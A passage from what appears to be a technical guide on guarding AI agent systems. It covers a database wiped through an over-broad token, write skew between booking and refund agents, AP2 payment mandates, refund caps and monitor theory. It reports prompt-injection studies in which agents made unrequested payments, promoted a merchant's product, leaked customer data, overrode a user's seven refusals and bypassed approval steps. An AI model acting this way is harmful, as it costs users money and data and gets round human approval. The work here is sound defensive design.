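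Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request was properly authenticated and that the API carried it out immediately. Users who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the API had no such delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Railway already knew that deletion worked differently through its API and its dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. An employee replied that API deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The online store program Spree had the same kind of gap.

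Accounts of the recovery differ, mostly because they date from different days. In his first post, Crane wrote that PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine reported that the company couldn't fully recover data from the past few months, but its article doesn't mention Railway's later recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a later post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (ABC News) that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes of Cooper's involvement. A legal commentary on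 Mondaq adds that this followed an outage of more than 30 hours.

Railway and its customer agree on the recovery, so it was probably complete or close to it. Even so, the rental businesses had customers at the counter on Saturday morning and no record of their reservations.

### Making a deletion survivable

An idempotency key doesn't protect against a mistaken deletion, because a single request does all the damage. A narrower credential would have stopped this one. Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that tokens could be limited to a single project or environment, but that the process for creating them made the broadest token the easiest to get. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted a production volume, but it could still have deleted the staging one. A token that could only change domains would have suited Crane's purpose better. In ITPro's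 *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account, with minimal rights and its own log. That only helps if the agent can't read files containing other people's tokens.

Delayed deletion limits the harm when a credential is too broad. When a deletion request arrives, the service marks the data and sets a time for a scheduled job to erase it, unless someone cancels first. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab described Railway's version, in which the delay is the default. The delay has to apply to every deletion route, including old interfaces that few people use, because an agent will use whichever one it finds.

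The delay can cause problems for users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway user complains that a volume awaiting deletion still counts against their storage limit, so they can't start a new service. They ask for a way to delete it immediately. If Railway offered one through the API, an agent could use it too, and the delay would no longer protect the data.

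A delayed deletion can also confuse the program that requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another user, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still in the list, concluded that the calls had failed and kept repeating them. Railway explained that the deletions were waiting out the 48 hours. A program that checks only whether the volume is gone will wrongly conclude that its request failed, so the service should report "scheduled for deletion" as a separate state. Railway also emails the owner a link to cancel. The email matters because a delay only helps if a person notices in time, and a 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, before most people return to work.

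A credential that can delete the original data should not be able to delete its backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume, and quoted its documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes them. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, after one call the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The disaster-recovery copies Railway keeps elsewhere survived, but Crane couldn't restore from them himself and didn't know for more than a day whether anyone could.

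Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests an SMS, an email or typing the volume's name. Typing the name wouldn't work, because an agent that can send the deletion request can send the name with it. An email wouldn't work either if the agent can read the inbox. The confirmation has to go through a channel the agent can't access, such as an app on the owner's phone, and the service should write the message from its own records. Crane would have seen what the agent had got wrong from a message such as "Delete production volume, last written to one minute ago".

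The travel agency can apply the same measures to its own tools. The agent's credential could let it cancel a booking but not erase a customer's history, and the cancellation tool could wait an hour before releasing the seat. Once the seat is released, the agency can restore the booking record but not necessarily the seat, because the airline may have sold it to someone else.

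## Several agents changing the same records

Suppose the travel company adds a second agent, which handles refunds. The booking agent works through the flights service and the refund agent through a payments service, and each service has its own database. Before the flights service issues a ticket, it checks with the payments service whether the payment has been approved and not refunded. Before the payments service refunds a payment, it checks with the flights service whether a ticket depends on it.

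### A booking and a refund at the same moment

Ana has paid $602.24 for offer 3152fa28 with payment 6eb3f148, but the booking is taking a long time. She opens a second chat and asks the refund agent for her money back, just as the booking agent finally calls book_flight:

| Milliseconds | Flights service | Payments service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Asks about the payment: approved, not refunded | |
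| 10 | | Asks about tickets: none uses this payment |
| 20 | All checks pass; stores the booking | |
| 30 | | All checks pass; records the refund |
| 40 | Issues the ticket | |
| 50 | | Returns $602.24 to Ana's card |

Ana now has both the ticket and her money. Neither agent made a mistake, and each service ran the right check and got an accurate result.

Neither database violates its own constraints. The bookings database has one booking for this payment, which satisfies the unique constraint. In the payments database, the payment's status changed from "approved" to "refunded", which the trigger allows. The wider foreign key would have blocked the refund, but it needs both tables in the same database.

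Serializable isolation in each database wouldn't prevent this write skew either, because it spans two databases. The refund searched the bookings database before the new booking was added, as if the refund had run first, but the booking checked the payments database before the refund was recorded, as if the booking had run first. Each order is valid within its own database, but the two contradict each other, and neither database has enough information to detect this.

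The developers can repair this by making both operations depend on the same row. Before booking, the flights service asks the payments service to claim the payment, using the conditional update that tests the status and fills in used_by. The refund then gets a matching condition, so that it applies only to unclaimed payments:

```sql
UPDATE payments SET status = 'refunded'
  WHERE id = '6eb3f148' AND status = 'approved'
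    AND used_by IS NULL;
```

Whichever command runs second changes no row, and the service refuses that request. Claims require some extra bookkeeping. If the flights service crashes after claiming the payment, Ana can't get a refund until someone finds out whether she has a ticket. Releasing old claims on a timer is risky, because a slow booking may still go through after the release. If an outside payment provider doesn't offer claims, the agency has to keep its own table of them. That works only if every refund passes through the agency, including those that staff would otherwise make in the provider's dashboard.

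### Which rules need coordination

Some rules survive this kind of overlap without any claims or locks. Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out a test for them, which they call invariant confluence. Imagine that two parties each take a copy of the same valid data and make changes that keep the rule true on their own copy. Someone then merges the copies, keeping both sets of changes. The rule is invariant confluent for those kinds of change if the merged data always satisfies it too. In the notation used earlier for invariants:

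```
I(s)                       the shared starting data is valid
I(s1) and I(s2)            each party's own copy is still valid
must always give  I(merge(s1, s2))
```

The parties can work separately without breaking the rule if and only if the condition holds. Otherwise they have to coordinate, which means one operation must sometimes wait for another. Ana's two services exchanged messages, but neither made the other wait, so an answer could be out of date by the time the service that requested it acted.

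The test gives different results for different operations on the same data:

| Rule | Changes that are safe without coordination | Changes that need it | How separate changes break the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payment for each booking exists | Adding payments and bookings | Deleting payments | One party deletes a payment while the other books with it |
| A payment has at most one booking | Cancelling bookings | Adding bookings | Both parties book with the same payment |
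| A balance is never negative | Deposits | Withdrawals | Each party takes $80 from the same $100 |
| An account has at least one administrator | Adding administrators | Removing them | There are two administrators, and each party removes a different one |
| Total spending stays within a budget | Cancelling purchases | New purchases | Each purchase fits the budget, but the two together don't |

The travel agent's invariant requires an approved payment. A refund removes that approval, so it can break the invariant just as deleting the payment would. This makes the first rule harder to satisfy than it looks, even though most systems rarely delete payments. Booking and refunding need to be coordinated, however carefully each service checks its own side.

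Developers can sometimes change the design so that a rule passes the test. Two parties that each pick customer numbers freely may pick the same one, but they can avoid this if one uses only odd numbers and the other only even numbers. A budget can be split in a similar way. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of a system with $100,000 to spend, in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. If the company gives each agent its own $50,000, they can't overspend together. But the second agent then can't make its $60,000 purchase, even if the first spends nothing, unless the two coordinate to move money between the shares.

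Coordination also limits speed. If an operation takes d seconds and others must wait for it, at most 1/d operations a second can change the same record. Bailis and colleagues calculated that servers in Virginia and Oregon that had to agree on every change could complete about 12 such operations a second, and that eight sites around the world could complete about two.

These limits hardly matter for Ana's payment, since a single payment rarely gets more than a few requests in its lifetime. They matter more for a budget that hundreds of agents share. They also matter a great deal if the waiting includes a model's thinking time. If an agent holds a record for a minute while it decides what to do, d is 60 seconds and the limit is one change a minute.

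### One arbiter for every change

Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, avoids separate checks altogether by letting only one program change the shared data. Each agent receives the part of the data that its job requires and sends proposals to this program. Sterling calls it a meta-agent, but it is ordinary code that runs through a checklist, so "arbiter" is a better name here. It handles proposals one at a time:

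1. It calculates what the data would look like after the proposed change.
2. It tests every invariant on that result.
3. If all of them hold, it stores the new data. If one fails, it rejects the proposal or sends it to a person.
4. It adds the decision and the reason to a log that nobody can edit.

With the $100,000 budget, the arbiter approves the $45,000 purchase and then rejects the $60,000 one, because the total would be $105,000.

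Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach. The reasoning is the same as for preconditions, with the arbiter as the only program that can change the data. The proof covers agents that hallucinate or follow an attacker's instructions. It also covers bugs in the code that applies a proposal, because the arbiter tests the outcome whether or not the request looked harmless. Write skew can't occur, since it needs two writers that check separately. According to Sterling, a language model generated about 90% of the appendix of formal proofs, and earlier versions of some proofs contained errors. The main result doesn't depend much on the appendix, because the short argument for it is easy to check by hand.

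The assumptions are harder to satisfy than they appear in the proof. As with a gate, nothing may bypass the arbiter, and its facts and rules must be right, which Sterling puts outside the scope of the proof. The arbiter must also control all the data that the rules mention, which for the travel company includes both tickets and payments. If the airline keeps the tickets, the arbiter works from a copy, and the airline's staff can cancel a booking without going through the arbiter.

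One of Sterling's applications is billing for drug tests under Arizona's public health insurance. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive test may have three detailed tests in 90 days. After a positive result, the limit becomes one in seven days. In the example, David's detailed test on 23 March is negative. On 26 March a simpler test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test the same day. The insurance doesn't cover this test, because the positive result has changed the limit and David has already had a detailed test that week. A billing agent that still has the old limit will treat it as covered. The arbiter can apply the new limit because it has the clinical, laboratory and billing records.

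Agents can still prepare proposals in parallel under this design, but all decisions pass through one queue. If each decision takes 10 milliseconds, the system can make 100 a second across all its customers, whereas a database mostly delays only the requests that conflict. The data behind a proposal may also change while the agent is preparing it, and if the proposal is rejected, the agent has to start again.

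Arbitration is much more disruptive when a person has to decide. The proofs for that version assume that all activity stops until the person answers, so that the decision applies to the current data. Sterling argues that this matches medical practice, where everyone waits for the doctor. A travel company couldn't stop every booking while a manager considers one refund. It could run a separate arbiter for each customer, but only for rules that never involve two customers, which excludes rules about a company-wide budget or the last seat on a flight. The claim on Ana's payment applies the same idea to a single row, with the database as arbiter.

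### Two successful agents and a faulty release

An arbiter can only enforce written rules. When people set several agents to work on a shared system, the rule is often just that the result should make sense. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a case of this in *CoAgent* on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of computers. Kubernetes keeps records called deployments, which specify the image (a packaged version of a program) each service should run.

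A faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments, including one called geo. A repair agent had to find and fix every affected deployment. At the same time, a release agent had to prepare a "canary" for geo, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of the real traffic:

1. The repair agent listed the deployments and found three with the wrong image.
2. After 4.5 seconds, the release agent read geo's image, which was still the faulty one.
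3. After 6.1 seconds, it created the canary with that image.
4. After 8.2 seconds, the repair agent corrected the three deployments on its list.

Both agents reported success, and the canary kept the faulty image. This couldn't have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If the repair had finished first, the release agent would have copied the good image, and if the release had finished first, the repair agent would have found four faulty deployments instead of three. The repair agent's final check listed the new canary, but the agent decided it wasn't part of the incident. Nothing raised an alarm, because the canary wasn't due to run until the next release.

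A common precaution is to give each agent different files or records to change. That wouldn't have helped here, because each agent's work depended on something the other was changing, even though the two never changed the same record. Another precaution is to give each agent its own copy of the data and merge the copies at the end. But nobody can copy a live cluster this way, and text-merging tools don't detect when one change removes the reason for another.

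A rule, enforced by the cluster, that every canary must run the same image as its service would have helped, but someone would have had to think of it in advance. The cluster would have accepted the canary at 6.1 seconds, when the two images matched, and rejected the correction of geo at 8.2 seconds. The error message could then have pointed the repair agent to the canary.

### The price of locks and retries

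Databases have two standard ways to make concurrent transactions produce the same result as running them one at a time in some order, and neither requires knowing any of the rules. Lyu and colleagues tried both on agents, treating each agent's whole task as one transaction.

With two-phase locking, an agent locks each record before reading or writing it and keeps its locks until the task is finished. Several agents can share a lock for reading, but a writer needs the record to itself. In the canary case, both agents first read many records. Each then tried to change a record the other had locked for reading, so after about 16 seconds neither could continue. The system broke this deadlock by undoing the release agent's work and restarting it.

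With optimistic concurrency control, agents work without locks. When an agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If so, it discards the work and the agent starts over. The release agent had read the state of the whole cluster, so each of the repair agent's three corrections counted as a conflict. The release agent lost about 32 seconds of work, although only the canary's image was wrong. The method also normally keeps changes in a private buffer until the final check, which is impossible when an agent has to apply a change to a live cluster to test it.

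The researchers then ran ten pairs of tasks, ten times each, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. Five pairs involved simulated office work and five involved repairs to a cluster. Speed and token cost are relative to running one agent after the other:

| Method | Speed | Token cost | Conflicts per trial | Canary case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 1.00 | 1.00 | None | 50.2 s, good image |
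| No coordination | About 1.5 | About 1 | Not detected | 31.8 s, faulty image |
| Locks | 1.04 | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks | 53.1 s, good image |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 aborts | 63.7 s, good image |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | Repaired by the agents | 32.8 s, good image |

When two agents ran at once without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. The researchers designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so this figure doesn't estimate how often agents conflict in practice. Locks and retries made the results much more reliable but removed nearly all the benefit of running two agents at once.

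Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found much lower overhead. In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, checking for changes at the end increased token use by about 8% in one workload and had no clear effect in the others. Locks raised token use by up to 1.6 times with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude.

Part of the difference is that Khan's software sometimes dropped conflicting work without redoing it. In one workload, an editor and a reviewer shared a document, and both methods discarded the reviewer's change in every session. This avoided the tokens a retry would use, but the user lost that work. When Khan forced conflicts and counted the repeated work, the extra token use came to about 108% of the abort rate, so a system that aborted almost every time would use roughly twice as many tokens. This is close to the factor of 1.83 that Lyu and colleagues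 measured, although the two studies define the rate differently. Retries add few tokens where conflicts are rare, which a company can check by counting its conflicts.

The payment rule avoids most of this overhead because its lock lasts only for the milliseconds in which the database claims the payment, and the agent does its reasoning before or after. Locks add a lot of overhead when they have to protect everything an agent has read, which is necessary if nobody has specified which facts matter.

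### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent, the system built by Lyu and colleagues, relies on the model to decide which facts matter. A program between the agents and their tools fixes an order for the agents before they start. All of them then run at once, and the program tries to produce the result that this order would have given:

- **Reading:** an agent gets data that includes the changes of agents before it in the order and leaves out those of agents after it.
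- **Writing:** changes take effect immediately. If a change arrives too late for its place in the order, the program undoes the changes that should have come after it, as far as necessary, and puts them in the right sequence.
- **Notification:** if an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the program tells the later agent. The model then judges whether the change affects its plan and repairs only the parts that depend on it.

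Notifications go in one direction only, because otherwise agents could correct each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent must set x to half of y, and the other must set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each then learns of the other's change, both correct their result to 2, then to 1, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores whatever the second does. The second agent learns that x is 4, sets y to 2 and stops.

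In the canary case, the release agent got a notification when the repair agent corrected geo, then reread geo's image and changed the canary's image, leaving the rest of its work alone. This update took 6.4 seconds from the correction, compared with about 29 seconds for discarding the work and redoing it.

Each tool must declare what it reads and writes, and each change that the program may need to undo must come with a way to undo it. Writing such tools by hand is slow, so a second model with read-only access to the system can write them while the agents work. Over 71 cluster tasks, this model built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes to the system, and the changes from all 12 could be undone.

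Payments and emails can't be undone, so the program holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finished. If the booking agent came first, the refund agent would wait, and its check would then find the ticket. But a travel agent's most important calls are charges, tickets and refunds, so these would mostly run one after another, and the company would gain little speed where conflicts matter most. The method also works only if both agents' calls pass through the same program, which isn't notified when a customer cancels on the airline's website.

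Lyu and colleagues prove that the final result matches the chosen order, but their proof assumes that agents always judge notifications correctly. In five of the 100 trials, the model received the notification and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. The researchers used a cheap model and expect stronger ones to do better.

An error rate of 5% may be acceptable for preparing a canary that someone will review, but not for deciding whether a ticket has a payment. The two approaches can work together, with a constraint or claim protecting the few rules that must never fail and notifications reducing other mistakes caused by outdated information.

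### Stale facts passed from one agent to another

An agent can cause problems by acting on an outdated record, even if it doesn't change any records itself. Khan describes several agents arranging a trip. The flight agent reads that Ana, say, is travelling on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing the booking. Meanwhile, another agent changes the date to 21 June at her request. The flight agent then books a flight for 14 June, and every check on the payment passes.

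Khan calls this stale generation and defines it by the order of three events and a difference in values:

```
A reads the record  <  B changes it  <  A acts
the value that A read  ≠  the value that B wrote
```

A program can search logs for this pattern, and Khan used a proof tool to show that the search finds every case in a log and reports nothing else. The usual protection is a version check, which rejects A's change if a record has changed since A read it. But many systems run this check only when an agent writes, because in an ordinary database a reader can't damage the data.

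One of Khan's workloads shows why the version check isn't enough for agents. A reporter writes a support ticket, a triager reads it and sets a priority, and an engineer works out a solution. With GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 33 of 100 sessions without protection, and still occurred in three with the version check. In those three sessions, the reporter wrote the ticket twice, and the triager read only the first version. The triager then passed its conclusion to the engineer through the conversation without storing anything in the database, so the version check never ran.

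In the travel company, a planning agent might read Ana's date and tell the booking agent to book 14 June. The booking agent hasn't read the trip record itself, so a check on the records it has read would miss a later change to the date. Extending version checks to agents that only read, as Khan recommends, would solve part of this problem. The planning agent could also pass on the trip record's version number with the date, so that the booking tool can refuse the booking if the record has since changed.

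Not every stale fact affects the outcome. Khan ran some of the agents again with the current value in place of the old one and compared their decisions. In these cases, the old value was always a record that the agent had read before anyone had filled it in:

| Agent | Decision changed |
| --- | --- |
| Reviewer, who assesses a document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer, who uses a priority and a ticket | 18 of 33 |
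| Editor, who writes a definition from scratch | 0 of 100 |

The harm therefore depends on how much an agent relies on what it reads. A booking agent relies on the date completely.

It is less clear how common the problem is. Khan searched 600 recorded runs from a public collection and found no cases, but few of those systems let agents read and change the same records. In a test with a shared workspace, based on a published programming pattern, the problem occurred in 90 of 100 sessions. Companies will probably see it more often as they move from agents that only exchange messages to agents that share records.

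### Several calls from one agent

Even a single agent can produce conflicts of this kind if its harness runs several calls at once. Khan tested ToolNode, a component of the popular LangGraph framework. ToolNode starts all the calls from one model reply at the same time. The task was to create a database, prepare its structure, load data, build a search index and then send live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini put several of these calls into one reply in all 30 runs, and in 22 of those runs the calls took effect in the wrong order. In some runs, the harness directed traffic to a database that didn't exist yet.

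This wasn't visible in the conversation, because ToolNode listed the results in the order the model had requested them. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one call at a time and never triggered the fault. Khan used the released version of ToolNode but simulated the tools and their delays, so the 22 cases can't show how often the fault occurs in real systems. Running the calls one after another removed the fault.

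An AI travel agent might call charge_card and book_flight in the same reply. If the booking reaches the server first, a flights service that checks for payment will refuse it, and the agent can retry once the charge has gone through. A service without that check would issue the ticket, and if the bank then declined the card, the customer would have a ticket that nobody had paid for.

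## Valid calls that nobody intended

In the *NOMOS* banking test, no money reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent followed the attacker's hidden text and made a payment the customer hadn't asked for. Each payee was already in the account's history, so the policy permitted the payment and the gate correctly allowed it.

The eight payments totaled $710. The attacker had wanted a transfer that included the account number of a friend who had recently had a pizza dinner with the customer. In seven of the eight runs, the agent sent the money to the friend. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, 11 of 140 runs contained payments of this kind, totaling $41,250. Most of that came from four $10,000 payments in a task where the customer had only asked a question.

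The gate had a rule against changes the customer hadn't requested, but it treated any payment to a known payee as requested. The researchers conclude that the rule would have to require a request for each specific payment, but they haven't tested this. The attacker gained nothing from these payments, but anyone who has ever sold the customer something is also a known payee, so a dishonest seller could profit from the same gap.

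A check on stored data can't test what a user wanted unless someone has recorded it. The bookings database records Ana's flight and the ledger records her payment, but neither records that she wanted to travel on 21 June. A company can get better evidence of what she wanted by asking her to approve the purchase and storing her approval somewhere the agent can't write to.

### Who signs what in AP2

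The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records such approvals with digital signatures. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys.

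The signed record is a mandate, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. Either type can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

Several parties handle these mandates besides the shopping agent and the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, releases the means of payment, and a payment processor handles the payment for the merchant. The user reads and approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software, without a language model.

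| Document | Ana is present | Ana is away | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkout, with items and price | The merchant signs | The merchant signs | The merchant, when the agent returns it |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Ana signs | Whoever checks the matching closed mandate |
| Closed checkout mandate | Ana signs | The agent signs | The merchant |
| Closed payment mandate | Ana signs | The agent signs | The credential provider, the payment network and the payment processor |

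Suppose Ana wants to fly on 21 June if the price falls to $650 or less, and then goes to work:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with these limits, an expiry time and the agent's own public key. The trusted surface shows them to Ana, who approves them with her fingerprint, and signs them for her.
2. The price falls to $602.24. The airline signs a checkout for the flight at that price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the checkout, which is a short fingerprint of its contents.
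4. The credential provider verifies the signatures, the payee and the amount, and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The airline compares the hash with the checkout it created, tests the purchase against Ana's limits and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout, and returns a signed receipt.

AP2 requires each party to run these checks in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of its communication. The checks cover much of the condition for book_flight, because the payment mandate names the payee, the amount, the currency and the exact checkout. The forged payment result that Varda accepted would also fail the checks, because the forger couldn't produce the payment processor's signature.

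The current limits don't suit flights well. The limit on items in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists acceptable product numbers, but Ana's offer may not have a number yet when she signs. The travel company could define a new limit for route and date, but the airline would also have to support it, because a verifier must reject any limit it doesn't recognise. If the airline doesn't support the new limit, it can return an error that brings Ana back to approve the exact flight.

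A payment network also can't expect a mandate with every purchase an agent makes. *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), activates mandates only when both the business and the agent's platform support them.

### The step before the signature

Software can verify everything after Ana signs, but the agent writes the text she signs. In AP2, the agent determines what the user wants and then assembles the mandates, but the specification doesn't cover how. If the model wrongly writes 14 June and Ana doesn't notice, her signature is genuine and every later check passes. When she is away, the model also chooses among the purchases that fit her limits.

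Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this step in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping system on AP2's earlier design, in which the user stays present and signs separate mandates for the intent, the cart and the payment. Four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the customer always asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

In one attack, a merchant hid instructions in a product description. The merchant's product came first in all 10 runs, and in 6 of them the ranking clearly contradicted what the customer had asked for. In 10 runs without hidden text, no irrelevant product came first. In the other, a customer claimed to be somebody else. The system disclosed another customer's data in 2 of 10 runs and partly attempted to in 3 more.

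In the second attack, the ownership check failed because the system took the customer's identity from the conversation. The first attack is harder to prevent, but the experiment measured only rankings. A customer in this design still has to approve the cart and can see which shoes are in it. The experiment therefore shows that a merchant can influence the agent's choice, but not that customers pay for shoes they would have refused.

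A stronger claim comes from Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera, in *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster at the 2026 security conference DEF CON 34. They put text in a single product description and followed it through AP2's reference implementation. They describe five attacks, with these results:

- The agent presented the wrong product.
- It went ahead although the user had said no seven times.
- It passed eight points that were supposed to require a person, including a one-time password.
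- It disparaged a competitor's product with invented reviews.
- It let the poisoned listing corrupt a later, unrelated purchase.

According to the poster, every attack produced a valid signed payment mandate for a purchase the user had never approved. This shouldn't be possible if a person has to approve the purchase on a separate screen and refusing produces no signature. The attacks probably worked because the agent in the tested software could complete the approval steps itself. The poster's abstract doesn't give the number of trials or the AP2 version, and AP2's sample programs only imitate payment companies. The result is a good reason to test a real wallet's approval screen, but it doesn't show that a real wallet would have signed.

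*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses version 0.2 and reaches the same conclusion about the step before the signature. It lists 48 threats and rates 8 of them high in at least one of five ways to deploy the protocol. The researchers also built a scanner for these threats but haven't yet run it on public deployments.

### Limits as the designers' answer

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 is designed to limit the harm from a malicious product listing. The merchant's signature fixes what is on offer, and the limits in the mandate cap the loss. If an attacker takes control of Ana's agent after she has signed, the worst result should be an unsuitable flight costing at most $650.

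That is an improvement on giving an agent a card number, but the agent also drafts the limits. If the agent reads hidden text before Ana signs, it can propose a limit of $6,500 and a longer list of merchants, and she has to notice the changes before signing. The units are also unclear. The AP2 documentation defines the limit on an amount in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example, and two companies that read a limit differently would disagree by a factor of 100.

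The protocol's rule against reuse is weaker than one would expect. The agent must not use one open mandate for several overlapping purchases, but credential providers, networks and payment processors only "may" reject them. The rule is therefore compulsory only for the agent, which the designers treat as a possible attacker. The documentation suggests using ordinary code to control access to the agent's signing key, which helps if the agent's company implements it properly. A credential provider could protect itself with a unique constraint on the open mandate's hash, unless the mandate allows repeat purchases.

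The approval screen matters just as much. In one example in the documentation, the agent's request carries the text for the screen separately from the mandate, so the two could differ. A careful wallet would build the screen from the mandate, or at least compare the two. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign for Ana after she approves, in which case the company must keep the signing key out of the agent's reach.

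Other projects aim to let more companies see what the user approved. Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent links identity, intent and action in one record for consumers, merchants and card issuers, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*. Merchants can use the record to decide whether to ask for more confirmation. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group led by Mastercard and Visa will develop both Verifiable Intent and AP2. EMVCo, the technical body for card payments, has also released a draft framework. These records should make disputes easier to settle, but a model may still have drafted what the user approved.

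### Harm in small amounts

A series of calls can do harm even when each one is within the limit. Suppose the travel company lets its refund agent pay up to $100 without asking staff. A customer who invents 60 complaints and gets a $95 refund for each one costs the company $5,700.

The server can catch this by keeping a total of each customer's refunds. If each customer may receive at most $300 in any 30 days, the first three refunds bring the total to $285. The fourth would make it $380, so the server refuses it or sends it to staff. The server has to check and update the total in one atomic operation, or two simultaneous refunds could both pass.

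This works only if the total covers all the refunds that belong together:

| How the refunds are spread | Highest total on any record | Total loss | What would catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One account | $285 | $285 | The customer's total |
| 20 accounts, three refunds each | $285 | $5,700 | A total for each card or person |
| One account, four refund agents with separate records | $285 | $1,140 | One record for all four agents |
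| One person at ten companies | $285 | $2,850 | Shared records between the companies |

Limiting the total refunded to each card fails if the attacker has 20 cards. A company-wide limit doesn't depend on identifying anyone. A limit of $2,000 a day would stop the refunds after the twenty-first, when they total $1,995. But it would also stop honest customers' refunds for the rest of the day, so an attacker could use it to disrupt the business. Sending later refunds to staff for review would be less damaging than refusing them. Sharing records between companies would catch more abuse, but it raises privacy problems and requires the companies to agree on who counts as the same person.

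AP2 has a budget limit that works like the customer's total. With a budget of $1,000, Ana's agent could buy a $602.24 flight and a $350 hotel stay, but not a $100 transfer as well, because the total would be $1,052.24. The budget applies to one mandate, so two such mandates allow $2,000. One mandate could also allow $2,000 if it accepts cards from two credential providers and each counts only the payments it handles.

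In the *NOMOS* test, a limit of $10,000 per payment would have allowed all four large transfers, but a daily limit of $15,000 would have stopped the second.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) explains why some of these rules are harder than others. He considers monitors that watch the steps of a running program and stop it before it takes a forbidden one. A gate is a monitor of roughly this kind, although it usually rejects a call and lets the agent continue. Schneider shows that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

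- Each run satisfies or breaks the policy on its own, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation is visible after a finite number of steps.

With P(r) meaning that run r satisfies the policy, and x standing for the beginning of a run:

```
a set of runs is acceptable  if and only if  P(r) for every r in it
not P(x)   implies   not P(x followed by any further steps)
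not P(r)   implies   not P(x) for some finite beginning x of r
```

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties, meaning that they require that something bad never happens. The conditions are necessary for enforcement but not always sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to see the relevant steps and prevent them.

| Policy | Can a monitor of one agent's run enforce it? |
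| --- | --- |
| No ticket without an approved payment | Yes, if the monitor can read the ledger and no other program can interfere |
| At most $300 in refunds per customer in 30 days | No, because refunds in other runs count too |
| A receipt follows every charge | No, because the receipt can always come later |
| Hidden text has no effect on which product the agent chooses | No, because this compares the run with one that has no hidden text |
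| The agent buys only what Ana wants | No, because her wish isn't one of the steps |

The company can solve the refund problem by treating all its agents' refunds as one long run and putting the monitor at the shared record, which is what a total on the server does. When refunds pass through another company, the monitor again covers only part of the run.

A deadline of, say, ten minutes would make a missing receipt detectable, but stopping the agent at that point wouldn't send the receipt.

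Unlike the other rules, the rule about hidden text can't be checked from the record of a single run. A developer could run the agent again without the product descriptions and compare the choices. But an honest description should also change the choice, so a difference doesn't prove an attack.

A mandate helps with Ana's wish by recording her approval as a step. The monitor can then enforce "no purchase without a matching approval", which meets all three conditions. However, what Ana approved may still differ from what she wanted.

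### When one agent asks another

Ana's travel agent may ask a hotel company's agent to cancel her room. The hotel's booking service then has to decide whose permission to check, and the answer depends on what it receives:

| What the service receives | What it can check | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hotel agent's own credentials | Whether this agent may cancel rooms | Anyone who persuades the agent can cancel any guest's room |
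| Ana's full sign-in, passed along | Whether Ana may cancel this room | Every agent in the chain can do everything Ana can |
| A token that names Ana, the agent and the task | Whether Ana may do it, the agent may do it and the task includes it | Each company has to support the same kind of token |

The last design gives the agent only the rights that all three sources allow:

```
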